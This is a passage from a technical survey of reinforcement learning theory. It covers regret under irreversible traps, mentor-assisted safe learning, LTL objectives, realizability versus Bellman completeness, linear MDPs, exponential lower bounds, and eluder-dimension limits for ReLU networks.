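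Let q be the probability that an algorithm presses the left button first. The best policy earns T−1 over T steps. If the left button is fatal, the algorithm's expected regret is q(T−1). If the right button is fatal, it is (1−q)(T−1). These add up to T−1, so the regret is at least (T−1)/2 in at least one of the two environments. Waiting first does not help, because it earns no reward and gives no information about which button is fatal. Therefore no algorithm can have sublinear regret in both environments, even though each is deterministic and has only three states.

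Optimism makes traps more dangerous. Suppose an agent has a known action that gives a reward of 0.9 on every step, and a button it has never pressed. R-max assigns the button the maximum value of 1 per step, so the agent presses it, even if it leads to a trap. An agent that never presses the button avoids any trap behind it, but loses 0.1 per step if the button would have led to a state that gives 1 per step.

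PAC-MDP guarantees avoid the impossibility result by comparing the agent's policy with the best policy from the agent's current state. A step counts as a mistake when the agent's policy is worth more than ε less than that best policy. In the dead state, even the best policy earns nothing, so every action there is optimal. An agent that presses the fatal button therefore makes one mistake in total, although its regret against the best policy from the start is T−1.

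Some definitions of regret have the same effect. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes a version for repeated episodes without a true reset. The comparison policy acts optimally in the current episode but inherits the results of the agent's earlier behaviour, so a trap the agent has already entered is part of the starting situation for both. Kosoy observes that algorithms designed to keep this kind of regret low across sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

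### Asking for help

An agent can avoid unknown traps only if it has some information that does not come from trying actions itself. Kosoy's agent can let an advisor act in its place at any step and observe the action the advisor takes. The advisor must never take an action that lowers the best achievable long-run reward, and in every state its probability of taking the best long-term action must be above some fixed minimum. The agent also needs a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor that includes the true one.

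The algorithm periodically picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and follows the best policy for it. The agent takes an action only if the advisor might take it under every hypothesis that is still plausible. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the advisor. Total regret grows as the 3/4 power of the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), and the number of delegations grows as the 1/4 power. For a horizon of 100 million steps, these powers are 1 million and 100.

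The constants are much less favourable, because the bound on average regret also grows as the 3/2 power of the number of hypotheses. With 1,000 hypotheses, the bound is informative only at effective horizons above 10¹⁹ steps, even ignoring the theorem's unspecified constant.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the list of hypotheses with an assumption about similarity. They assume that if a mentor takes an action in one situation, the same action is almost as safe in a nearby situation, with safety falling by at most L times the distance between the two. The agent tries to match the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe over T steps and learns only from the mentor's answers.

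The similarity assumption is not enough by itself. Suppose situations are random points between 0 and 1, L is 1, and the line is divided into 10,000 sections, in each of which one of two actions is safe. Over a million steps, an agent that asks 1,000 questions learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. Elsewhere it has to guess, and it is wrong about 450,000 times. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but together they leave the agent with about a 1 in 75,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe, while the mentor is perfectly safe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove more generally that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, then in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

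They get a positive result by also assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. Their agent runs a standard learning algorithm, but asks the mentor for help if the current situation is far from every earlier query in which the mentor chose the proposed action. The algorithm makes few mistakes, and the distance check limits the harm from each one.

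Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to MDPs with traps, no resets and infinitely many states. They split regret into the loss from reaching worse states than the mentor would and the loss from choosing worse actions in those states. They show that an agent that reliably avoids catastrophe keeps both losses small. Regret relative to the mentor and the number of questions both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation.

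This guarantee covers a setting where most of the theory has none, but it quickly becomes vacuous as the number of dimensions, n, increases. Ignoring constants and logarithms, average regret falls to 0.1 after 10^(2n+2) steps, which is 10,000 steps for one dimension and 10²² for ten. A neural network that represents each situation with 1,000 numbers would need 10²⁰⁰² steps, unless the situations actually vary in far fewer dimensions. The paper acknowledges that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is. An initial set of recorded examples might considerably reduce the number of questions.

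Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe an agent that uses Bayesian inference over possible environments and can ask for help. According to Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, the reward guarantees in that line of work take past errors as given, so they do not rule out the loss in the three-state example.

### Exploring only where it is safe

An agent without a mentor can start from a set of states it knows to be safe and add others only when it can infer from its data that they are safe. In the three-state example, the agent can observe nothing at the start that distinguishes the two buttons, so it would stay there forever and earn nothing. The approach can work only if the agent can learn about untried actions from safe experience.

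Formal results of this kind therefore assume a lot. Plaut, Zhu and Russell describe two algorithms that are guaranteed to satisfy safety constraints that are initially unknown. Both require regular resets, direct observation of the safety costs, and a policy known in advance to be safe with some margin. Other work on safe exploration, by Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) and Turchetta and colleagues (2016), uses Bayesian inference to predict what is safe, but has no regret bounds.

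### Goals with no deadline

Resets do not make every objective learnable. Some researchers specify goals in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about infinite runs, such as "the pole always stays up" or "the car eventually reaches the goal". The value of a policy is the probability that its run satisfies the formula. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that a formula is PAC-learnable in every finite MDP only if some fixed number of steps always settles whether a run satisfies it. "The pole stays up for 100 steps" meets this condition, but "the pole always stays up" does not, because the pole could still fall after any number of steps.

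Their simplest example again has three states: a start, a goal and a dead end. One action moves the agent from the start to the goal with probability p, and the other moves it to the dead end with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays where it is. Repeating the right action reaches the goal with certainty, and repeating the wrong one never does. Until the agent has seen a transition out of the start, it can only guess, so to choose correctly with probability 1−δ it needs at least

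$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

samples. With δ = 0.05, that is about 230 samples for p = 0.01 and 2.3 million for p = 0.000001. Because p can be arbitrarily small, no number of samples is enough for every environment of this size. The agent may restart as often as it likes, and even a simulator that can sample any action in any state does not help.

Discounting removes the problem by giving distant events almost no weight. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.000001, the value of the right action is only about 0.0001 of the maximum, so a wrong guess loses very little. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) generalises this idea, showing that an objective is learnable if a procedure can compute ever closer approximations to its value. The objective of eventually reaching a goal does not meet this condition, because two runs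 can be identical for a million steps and still differ in whether they ever reach the goal.

In 2021, Yang, Littman and Carbin tested existing LTL algorithms with p between 0.1 and 0.001, and the number of samples needed for 90% reliability rose steeply as p fell. Researchers have since obtained guarantees by giving the algorithm extra information about the environment. In *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) give an algorithm whose guarantee requires the user to supply one extra parameter. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) lists several quantities that can serve as this extra information, including the smallest transition probability and the expected distance to the goal. It also presents an algorithm that needs none of them and whose policies become optimal in the limit, but the user cannot know from this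 guarantee when to stop training.

### Systems that restart and systems that do not

Standard benchmarks such as Atari games and cart-pole restart on command. A language model that answers separate questions is also episodic, because a wrong answer to one question does not change the next. A coding agent working in a disposable copy of a computer is episodic too, as long as its actions have no effects outside the copy.

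An agent that can send email, spend money or change a live database does not fit this model, because a new conversation does not undo what it did in the last one. Robotic vehicles and surgical robots do not fit either. Training them in a simulator allows resets, but the resulting guarantee applies to the simulator.

Language models satisfy the episodic premise only because each new prompt starts a new episode. If the state is all the text so far, every token makes it longer, so the agent can never return to an earlier state. A conversation that never ended would therefore have an infinite diameter, and UCRL2's bound would not apply, even if every mistake were harmless.

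Other systems satisfy the formal definition even though their mistakes can be permanent. An algorithm that chooses drug doses can treat each patient as a new episode, so the next patient's arrival is a reset. An episodic regret bound still holds, but it counts a patient's death as a loss of at most H.

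## Realizability and Bellman completeness

For problems with too many states for a table, proofs about function approximation bound the number of samples needed using the size of the function class instead of the number of states. The function class is the set of functions from which the learner chooses. The bound typically grows with the logarithm of the class's size, so even an enormous class can require a manageable number of samples. These proofs assume that the class suits the environment, and the weaker assumptions of this kind are often not enough for such a bound.

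### What the class has to contain

In the blog post *An Incomplete Theory for RL*, the theorist Gene Li distinguishes three versions of realizability, according to what the learner represents:

- Model realizability: a class of MDPs contains the real environment.
- Value realizability: a class of Q-functions contains Q*.
- Policy realizability: a class of policies contains an optimal policy π*.

Each assumption implies the next. Computing the optimal Q-function of every model in a class gives a class of Q-functions that contains Q* and is no larger. Choosing the best action under each of those Q-functions gives a class of policies that contains π*. The reverse implications fail because each step discards information. If the sorting machine jammed 60% of the time instead of 50%, Q* would change but the best policy would not. Two environments can also have the same Q* while sending the agent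 to different states, as long as those states are equally valuable.

Agnostic learning relies on none of these assumptions. The learner is given a class of policies and must do nearly as well as the best one in it, even if that policy is far from optimal. Agnostic guarantees are routine in supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples. Li (2025) notes in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* that picking the predictor with the fewest training errors is close to the best possible method for any data distribution, if the class is not too complex. Reinforcement learning has no equally general result.

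Many proofs need more than realizability. One step of the Bellman update turns a function f for step h+1 into a function for step h:

$$(\mathcal{T}_h f)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\max_{a'} f(s',a').$$

A function class is Bellman complete if it contains the Bellman update of every function in it. This implies value realizability, because starting from zero after the last step and applying the update repeatedly produces Q*. Policy completeness is the corresponding condition for policies. It requires that for every policy π in the class and every step h, the class also contains a policy that takes the best action according to Q^π in every state at step h.

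Realizability is a condition on a single function, while completeness, the stronger condition, applies to every function in the class, including very inaccurate ones. Learning algorithms need completeness because they start from inaccurate functions and update them.

### How a correct class can still diverge

A 1996 example by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy shows the difference with two states and no decisions. The first state always leads to the second, and the second leads back to itself. Every reward is zero, so the true value of both states is zero. The learner has one feature, equal to 1 in the first state and 2 in the second, and estimates the values as w and 2w. Setting w to zero gives the true values exactly, so value realizability holds.

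Now suppose the learner repeatedly applies the Bellman update and finds the weight that best fits the result. Both states lead to the second state, whose estimated value is 2w, so the target for both is 2γw. The least-squares fit is

$$w_{t+1} = \arg\min_w \Big[(w - 2\gamma w_t)^2 + (2w - 2\gamma w_t)^2\Big] = \tfrac{6}{5}\,\gamma\, w_t.$$

With γ = 0.99, each round multiplies the weight by 1.188, so after 50 rounds the error is about 5,500 times its original size. The error keeps growing with more rounds, as it does for any γ above 5/6.

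Completeness fails because the updated function has the same value in both states, but every function in the class except zero is twice as large in the second state as in the first. Starting from w = 1, the estimates are 1 and 2 and the targets are both 1.98. The best fit is w = 1.188, which raises the estimate for the second state to 2.376 when it should have fallen to 1.98, and the next targets are computed from that estimate. If the learner had a separate weight for each state, the class would be complete and the error would shrink by 1% per round.

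The result also depends on how much weight the fit gives each state. If the data come from 100-step runs that begin in the first state, that state makes up only 1% of the data, and a fit weighted this way multiplies w by about 0.992, so the error shrinks. The divergence requires function approximation, bootstrapping (computing targets from the learner's own estimates) and off-policy data (data that do not come from the policy under evaluation), a combination researchers call the deadly triad. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that with on-policy data and linear features, a standard bootstrapping method converges to a good approximation.

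DQN combines all three ingredients. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) investigated when they cause trouble in deep Q-networks, and *Qgraph-bounded Q-learning* (2020) described the usual failure as "soft divergence", in which value estimates become inaccurate without growing forever. The theory has since improved mainly for linear features. According to *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026), a version of Q-learning with a target network and truncated estimates is provably stable, and needs about 1/ε² samples to come within ε of an error floor set by the features. That floor can matter, as in the two-state example, where truncating the estimates at some maximum B would stop the growth, but the weight would settle near 0.59B instead of zero. Q-learning with neural networks is still not fully understood.

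### Linear MDPs

The best-known environments in which linear features are provably enough are linear MDPs. Each state-action pair has a known list of d features, φ(s,a), and both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in them:

$$r_h(s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a), \theta_h\rangle, \qquad P_h(s'|s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a), \mu_h(s')\rangle.$$

The learner does not know θ or μ. Completeness follows because the expected value of the next state is a sum over s′ of P(s′|s,a) times the value of s′, and each term is linear in φ. The Bellman update of any function, even a highly nonlinear one, is therefore linear in φ, and so is the Q-function of every policy.

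Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, used this property to design LSVI-UCB, which extends UCBVI from tables to features. Instead of estimating each state-action pair separately, it fits a linear function to the observed rewards plus the estimated values of the next states, then adds a bonus:

$$Q_h(s,a) = \min\Big\{H,\; w_h^\top \phi(s,a) + \beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top \Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)}\Big\}.$$

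The matrix Λ summarises the feature vectors the agent has encountered at step h. The bonus is small if many of these vectors point in a similar direction to φ(s,a), even if the agent has never visited s. With one feature for each state-action pair, the bonus reduces to one based on visit counts.

LSVI-UCB has regret of order √(d³H³T) over T time steps, regardless of the number of states. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2022) improved this to d√(H³K) over K episodes, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. At this rate, ignoring constants and logarithms, reducing the average regret to 1 per 20-step episode takes 800,000 episodes with 10 features and 8 billion with 1,000.

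The guarantee is useful only when departures from linearity are small. Jin and colleagues show that if the transition probabilities are within ζ of linear, the regret bound grows by a term of ζdHT. The agent can lose at most 1 per time step, so its regret over T steps is at most T, and the bound is vacuous once ζ reaches 1/(dH). With d = 1,000 features and H = 20 steps, that threshold is 0.00005.

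Text generation is a linear MDP only if there are at least as many features as histories, which makes the representation no smaller than a table. This is because each combination of a history and a token leads with certainty to a different new history, and d features can describe at most d such outcomes independently.

### Good features that do not help

A series of lower bounds shows that a linear Q* is usually not enough for sample-efficient learning if the dynamics are not linear. The simplest hard case behind such results is a tree in which the agent goes left or right at each of H steps and only one leaf gives a reward. With 30 steps there are about a billion leaves, and an agent needs roughly half a billion episodes on average to find the right one. The learner can know everything about the tree except the position of the reward, so even model realizability holds. The class contains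 about a billion candidates, but the natural logarithm of its size is only about 21.

Features that allow accurate linear predictions may not help an agent infer the position of the reward from other leaves. A space with d dimensions can contain exponentially many vectors that are almost perpendicular to one another. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, assign such vectors to the branches of a tree. If the weight vector at each level equals the vector of the correct branch, the linear prediction is exactly 1 for that branch and close to 0 for all the others. The features are the same wherever the reward is, so they contain no information about its position, and an agent that tries a wrong leaf rules out only that leaf.

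The theorem states that an agent can need a number of episodes exponential in H even if linear functions approximate the Q-functions of all policies to within an error of order √(H/d). This holds even when there are only two actions, everything is deterministic and the agent knows the transitions. By the standard lemma on near-perpendicular vectors, about 17,000 features are enough to predict the value of every leaf of the 30-step tree to within 0.1. Du and colleagues also prove that learning can take exponentially many episodes even when a linear policy picks the optimal action in every state by a clear margin.

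A smaller approximation error does help. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) describes earlier algorithms that use a simulator to find a good policy. If the approximation holds for all policies, the policy they find falls short of optimal by at most about √d times the approximation error, where d is the number of features. With 17,000 features, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.1 would require an error below about 0.0008, ignoring constants and factors of the horizon.

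Weisz and colleagues proved that exact realizability of Q* is not enough, a question Du and colleagues had left open. Even when Q* is exactly linear in d known features and the agent has a generative model, a simulator it can query about any state and action, the number of queries needed is exponential in either d or H, whichever gives the smaller number. In their environments, each state has exponentially many actions with nearly perpendicular features, and rewards on the last step are random. At that step, the best action is better than the others by an exponentially small amount, so noise hides the difference. The difference is larger at each earlier step, so a wrong choice on the first step greatly reduces the expected return.

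A clear difference between the best action and the second-best makes the problem easy with a generative model. Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, show that it does not help an agent that has to start each episode at the beginning. In their environment, Q* is exactly linear and the best action is better than every other by at least a fixed constant. The agent learns about the best action only by taking it or by reaching the last step without falling into a terminal state. Every other action ends the useful part of the episode with a probability of at least one half, so the chance of surviving 40 such actions is less than one in a trillion. The number of actions is again exponential, at about 10¹⁵ for 10,000 features.

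These premises matter for language models. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens is much smaller than 10¹⁵ actions, although an agent that treats a whole paragraph as one action would have more than that. Text generation with an automatic checker is also deterministic. In fully deterministic environments where Q* is exactly linear, Wen and Van Roy's algorithm takes a suboptimal action at most d times, however many episodes it runs. But the bound of Du and colleagues applies to deterministic environments with known transitions. The two results differ only in whether the features are exact, and there is no reason to expect a trained network's features to be exact.

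### Completeness and large networks

Completeness would rule out these hard cases only in combination with a condition on exploration. It is also an odd assumption to make about a neural network, because adding functions to a class can destroy completeness, although it never destroys realizability. Engineers do not expect a learning algorithm to stop working because they made the network slightly larger. In the two-state example, the class that contains only the zero function is complete, adding all the multiples of the feature makes it incomplete, and adding every other function makes it complete again.

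A class of networks that could represent every function would be complete, but the logarithm of its size would be at least proportional to the number of states, so the guarantee would be no better than for a table. A smaller class may not be complete, and Steier warns that one can rarely verify completeness in advance. Zanette, in *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, notes that researchers consider the assumption too strong to hold in practice. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) gives a small counterexample showing that even completeness can be insufficient when the learner has only a fixed dataset that covers part of the environment.

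Li argues in *An Incomplete Theory for RL* that realizability is a more reasonable assumption than Bellman completeness, because very large networks can conceivably represent the true function with little error. This is plausible, but Du and colleagues proved their lower bound under approximate realizability. How much approximate realizability helps depends on the size of the error and on other properties of the environment. Model realizability suffices for efficient learning if the environment also has low coverability, meaning that a single distribution covers the states that any policy visits. For Q-functions, the known algorithms also need completeness, because of a difficulty called double sampling.

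In the sorting machine example, going fast on the second step earns 2 and then leads, with equal probability, to a running machine worth 2 or a jammed machine worth −2. The total is therefore 4 or 0, and the true Q-value is the average, 2. Each observed total differs from this by 2, so the correct function has an average squared error of 4. An incorrect function that values going fast at 2 and both outcomes at zero has a squared error of zero on this step, because the reward plus its value for the outcome is always 2. The noise increases the correct function's error, and the learner cannot simply subtract the noise because its size depends on which function is being tested.

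GOLF, a widely studied algorithm, removes the noise by comparing each candidate's squared error with the smallest error that any function in the class achieves on the same targets. This works if the class contains the true Bellman update, as completeness guarantees. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2024) instead lets the agent return to any state it has already seen, so it can repeat the same action many times and average the results. The paper proves that with these local resets, value realizability and low coverability are enough for learning from a polynomial number of episodes.

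Local resets are easy to provide for text, since a language model can restart from any earlier point in its answer. Double sampling is a problem only when the next state or the checker's verdict is random, as with an agent that browses the web or talks to people. Such an agent usually cannot return to an earlier state. The exploration condition remains a problem for both text and agents. If the theorem has to cover every possible policy, coverability is at least as large as the number of possible answers, because for each answer some policy writes it with probability 1.

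The first of two open problems in Li's post is whether value realizability and low coverability are enough for an agent without local resets. Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin conjecture that they are not. The question appears to be still open as of December 2026. Proving the conjecture would require an environment that is easy with local resets but hard without them, and theorists know of few such constructions.

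### Learning with only a policy class

Policy realizability might seem the natural assumption for the many practical methods, including PPO, that adjust a policy directly, but it is the weakest of the three assumptions and gives correspondingly worse results. In *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) prove that even with policy completeness, low coverability and a generative model, a deterministic algorithm that returns a policy from the class can need exponentially many samples in H. In their environments, only an exponentially small fraction of states are worthwhile, so an algorithm that queries an arbitrary state will almost always pick a worthless one. Unlike a class of Q-functions, a policy class contains no information about which states are valuable.

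The usual remedy is to give the agent exploratory resets, which let it start episodes from a distribution that covers the states good policies visit. Policy search by dynamic programming (PSDP) uses these resets to learn what to do on the last step, then works backward one step at a time to the first. If the class is policy complete, PSDP needs only polynomially many samples.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that without policy completeness, agnostic learning can take exponentially many samples, even when the reset distribution gives every state at least a sixth of the probability that any policy in the class gives it. Their example is a combination lock in which the agent almost never sees the same observation twice. A reset puts the agent on the correct path a quarter of the time, on a decoy path a quarter of the time, and in a failure state otherwise. The correct sequence of actions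 earns 1 on the correct path and 0 on the decoy path, and the failure state gives 1 or 0 at random. The average reward after a reset is therefore one half for every sequence, including the correct one. The agent learns nothing from resets and has to guess the whole combination from the real starting state.

That example depends on the class not containing an optimal policy. Li's second open problem was whether exploratory resets would be sufficient if the class did contain one (policy realizability). In August 2026, with the help of GPT 5.6 Pro, Li (2026) showed in *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets* that they would not. In the new construction, a run from the real start earns a reward only if the first half of its actions are correct. Resets into the second half give the same distribution of rewards whatever the agent does. After a reset into the first half, the distribution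 changes only if every remaining action is correct, including second-half actions that make no difference in a run from the real start. The agent therefore can't learn backwards from the end, because resets into the second half don't reveal which actions are correct.

Li also considers a stricter condition on the resets, called pushforward concentrability, under which the reset distribution must cover the results of every action in every state. The number of samples is then exponential in √H rather than H. PSDP learns one step at a time, and its error can multiply at every step. Li's algorithm learns blocks of √H steps by trying random sequences of actions, so errors multiply only at the boundaries between blocks. This is a large improvement, but with two actions, 100 steps and a coverage coefficient of 2, the main factor in the bound is still 4²⁰, or about a trillion.

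Combining a local simulator with exploratory resets does make agnostic learning possible in some environments where neither is enough alone. Krishnamurthy and colleagues give an algorithm for Block MDPs, in which a small number of hidden states generate a huge number of distinct observations, such as different images of the same room. The algorithm needs polynomially many samples under the same stricter coverage condition. It uses the resets to build a small tabular model that predicts the value of every policy in the class, then returns the policy with the highest predicted value.

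### Few samples, too much computation

These lower bounds count samples, so a faster computer does not help. Other problems need few samples, but the known algorithms take an impractical amount of computing time. Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin proved their result on local resets with such an algorithm, which has to search over all Q-functions consistent with the data. They also give a more efficient algorithm, but it requires stronger assumptions about coverage and the function class.

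Linear Bellman completeness has the same gap between what is statistically possible and what is computationally tractable. It assumes that the Bellman update of every linear function is linear. This is weaker than assuming a linear MDP, where the Bellman update of every function is linear. LSVI-UCB does not work under the weaker assumption because its bonus is not linear in the features, so the Bellman update of its estimates may not be linear. The alternative is to choose the most optimistic function among all those that fit the data, but this requires solving a hard optimisation problem before each round of exploration.

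*End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo, July 2026) closed the gap for environments with deterministic transitions, where rewards and starting states may be random. For each step in turn, the algorithm finds a small set of policies whose average features can be combined to give those of any other policy. Data from these policies are enough to estimate the values of the rest. The number of samples and the computing time are polynomial in d, H and 1/ε, and the number of actions can be infinite if the algorithm can find the best action for any weights. Earlier efficient algorithms handled only small numbers of actions or required a solver that could search over all states and actions at once.

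The computational question is still open for random transitions and many actions, but some related problems are provably hard. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (2025) proves hardness when the Q-functions of a given class of policies are linear but those of other policies need not be, an assumption between the two usual ones. The efficient algorithm of Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo also requires fixed features that are known in advance, whereas a neural network's features change throughout training.

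## Complexity measures and neural networks

The logarithm of a function class's size measures how much data it takes to identify the right function once the data cover the relevant inputs, but not how hard those data are to collect. The 30-step tree with one rewarding leaf, for example, was very hard to search even though its function class was small. Theorists therefore add a complexity measure that bounds how many times an agent can explore and still find that it was badly wrong about something new. This measure replaces the number of states in the tabular bounds.

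### Counting surprises

Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016), in *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable*, introduced a measure based on a table of errors. For each step h, the table has a row for every policy π the agent might follow to that step and a column for every candidate Q-function f. Each entry is the average amount by which f violates the Bellman equation in the states that π reaches:

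$$E_h(\pi,f) = \mathbb{E}_{s_h\sim\pi,\;a_h\sim\pi_f}\big[f(s_h,a_h) - r_h - \max_{a'} f(s_{h+1},a')\big].$$

Here π_f is the policy that takes the action with the highest value under f. The Bellman rank is the largest rank among these tables, where a table's rank is the fewest rows needed to express all its other rows as weighted sums.

Suppose a robot moves between ten rooms and sees a camera image that depends only on the room it is in. A policy affects the average error only through its probability of being in each room, so every row is a weighted sum of the same ten rows. The Bellman rank is therefore at most ten, even if there are billions of possible images. In the tree, a wrong candidate's prediction fails only near its own leaf, so almost all the rows are independent and the rank is about half a billion.

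A low rank limits how much the algorithm must explore, because the algorithm always follows the candidate that predicts the highest return. If the actual return falls short, that candidate has a large error in the states its own policy reaches, and the algorithm discards every candidate with a large error there. Once the agent has tried policies with enough linearly independent rows, no new policy can reveal a large error that the earlier ones missed. The number of episodes needed is polynomial in the rank and does not depend on the number of distinct observations.

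The eluder dimension, from Russo and Van Roy (2013), depends only on the function class. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, use a version in which the dimension at tolerance ε is the length m of the longest sequence of inputs such that, for every i up to m, some function fᵢ in the class satisfies

$$|f_i(x_i)-f^*(x_i)|>\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{j<i}\big(f_i(x_j)-f^*(x_j)\big)^2\le\varepsilon^2.$$

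In words, fᵢ nearly matches the true function f* on all the earlier inputs and is still wrong on the next one. (The full definition also takes the worst case over f* and over all larger tolerances.)

For example, suppose a drug works at or above some unknown dose between 1 and 100, or not at all. If it never works, someone who tries the doses in increasing order will be unsure about each one before trying it, because it could be the threshold. The eluder dimension is therefore 100, although seven well-chosen trials would be enough to find the threshold or show that there is none. For linear functions of d features, the dimension is about d, up to a logarithmic factor. It can also be small for classes that are far from linear. Li and colleagues show that it is at most d for the parity functions on d bits, even though writing these as monotone functions of a linear function would take at least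 2^(d/2) − 1 features.

Coverability depends on the environment and the set of policies. If d^π_h(s,a) is the probability that policy π takes action a in state s at step h, then

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \min_{\mu}\;\max_{\pi,h,s,a}\;\frac{d^{\pi}_h(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)},$$

where μ is any choice of one data distribution per step. Suppose a shop has a billion possible customers, who arrive at random, and makes each of them one of four offers. Choosing offers at random covers every policy to within a factor of four, so the coverability is 4, not 4 billion. In text generation the policy chooses the states it reaches, so no single distribution works this well.

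Two later measures are more general. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025) describes the Bellman-Eluder dimension, which applies the eluder definition to Bellman errors and replaces single inputs with distributions over states and actions. It covers problems with either a low Bellman rank or a low eluder dimension. The decision-estimation coefficient measures the best trade-off an agent can make in one round between the reward it gives up and the information it gains. It also gives lower bounds, so a large value means the problem itself is hard. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2025), in *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs*, note that the upper and lower bounds still differ by the logarithm of the number of models. Their version is the first of its kind to achieve √T regret in Bellman-complete environments,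 matching the optimistic algorithms.

### A neuron that is active almost nowhere

These measures work well for tables, linear functions and environments with few hidden states. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021) observe in *Going Beyond Linear RL* that the Bellman rank is hard to bound for neural networks. The eluder dimension is easier to analyse, but it is enormous even for a single neuron.

A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs zero if the result is negative. If the inputs are points on a sphere of radius 1, the weights form a vector u of length 1, and the constant is −0.9, then the output is positive only within about 26 degrees of u. This region covers a seventh of a circle but less than one part in 10³⁶ of a sphere in 100 dimensions, because almost every point on such a sphere is nearly perpendicular to u.

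Li and colleagues show that, for a unit whose output never exceeds ε, the sphere has room for at least (1/2ε)^(d/2) caps, with the centre of each lying outside all the others. With ε = 0.1, that is about 3,000 caps in ten dimensions and 10³⁵ in 100. If the true function is zero everywhere, an agent that tests the centre of one cap sees a zero and rules out only that cap's unit. The unit on each untested cap still fits all the data but is wrong at that cap's centre. The centres therefore form the kind of sequence whose length the eluder dimension measures.

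Dong, Yang and Ma (2021) independently found the same result in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*. They also proved that if the reward is the output of one unknown ReLU unit, every algorithm needs on the order of ε^−(d−2) trials in the worst case to find a near-optimal action, even without noise.

The ReLU's large eluder dimension comes from its flat region. A single unit whose slope is always well above zero has a modest eluder dimension. Switching to a leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope where an ordinary ReLU is flat, helps for a single unit, but a two-layer network can combine two leaky units into an exact ReLU, which restores the flat region.

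Typical regret bounds for these problems are of order √(dim·T), where T is the number of rounds and dim is the eluder dimension at tolerance 1/T. At this tolerance, the errors too small to count add up to at most 1. For ten-dimensional inputs, weights of length at most 1 and a million rounds, the dimension of linear functions is below about 1,400, according to a bound listed in *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025). For a ReLU unit in the same setting, the dimension is at least about 10²⁷. This makes √(dim·T) more than 10¹⁶, so the regret bound is uninformative, because an agent can lose at most a million.

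This gets worse as the number of rounds, T, grows. *Conservative Dual Policy Optimization for Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2022) points out that the dimension at tolerance 1/T is at least of order T^(d−1). The bound is therefore at least of order T^(d/2), which is not sublinear for any d of 2 or more. A coarser tolerance makes the bound formally sublinear but hardly more useful. Balancing the two sources of error gives regret of order T^(d/(d+1)) at best. In 100 dimensions, average regret would then fall to 0.1 only after about 10¹⁰¹ rounds.

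Optimism can also increase the number of samples an agent needs. Dong and colleagues consider a reward that is actually linear, with an agent that allows for any two-layer network of width d. The optimistic algorithm needs exponentially many samples because it keeps testing places where a cap might give a higher reward. Their alternative algorithm avoids this by aiming for a local maximum, an action that no small change improves. For two-layer networks, it does so with regret of order T^(3/4). But in the cap example every action in the flat region counts as a local maximum, so an agent can meet this guarantee while earning no reward.

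### Theorems about networks

Some theorems do cover neural networks. They avoid the ReLU example by restricting the network, the target function or the data.

One approach makes the network so wide that training barely moves each weight. The output then stays close to a linear function of fixed features, the gradients of the output at the initial weights. The neural tangent kernel measures the similarity between inputs using these features. *On Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) adds an exploration bonus based on the features and proves sublinear regret when the kernel is simple enough. The proof assumes a two-layer network with a smooth activation, in which only the first layer is trained, and that the Bellman update of every bounded function lies in a class associated with the kernel.

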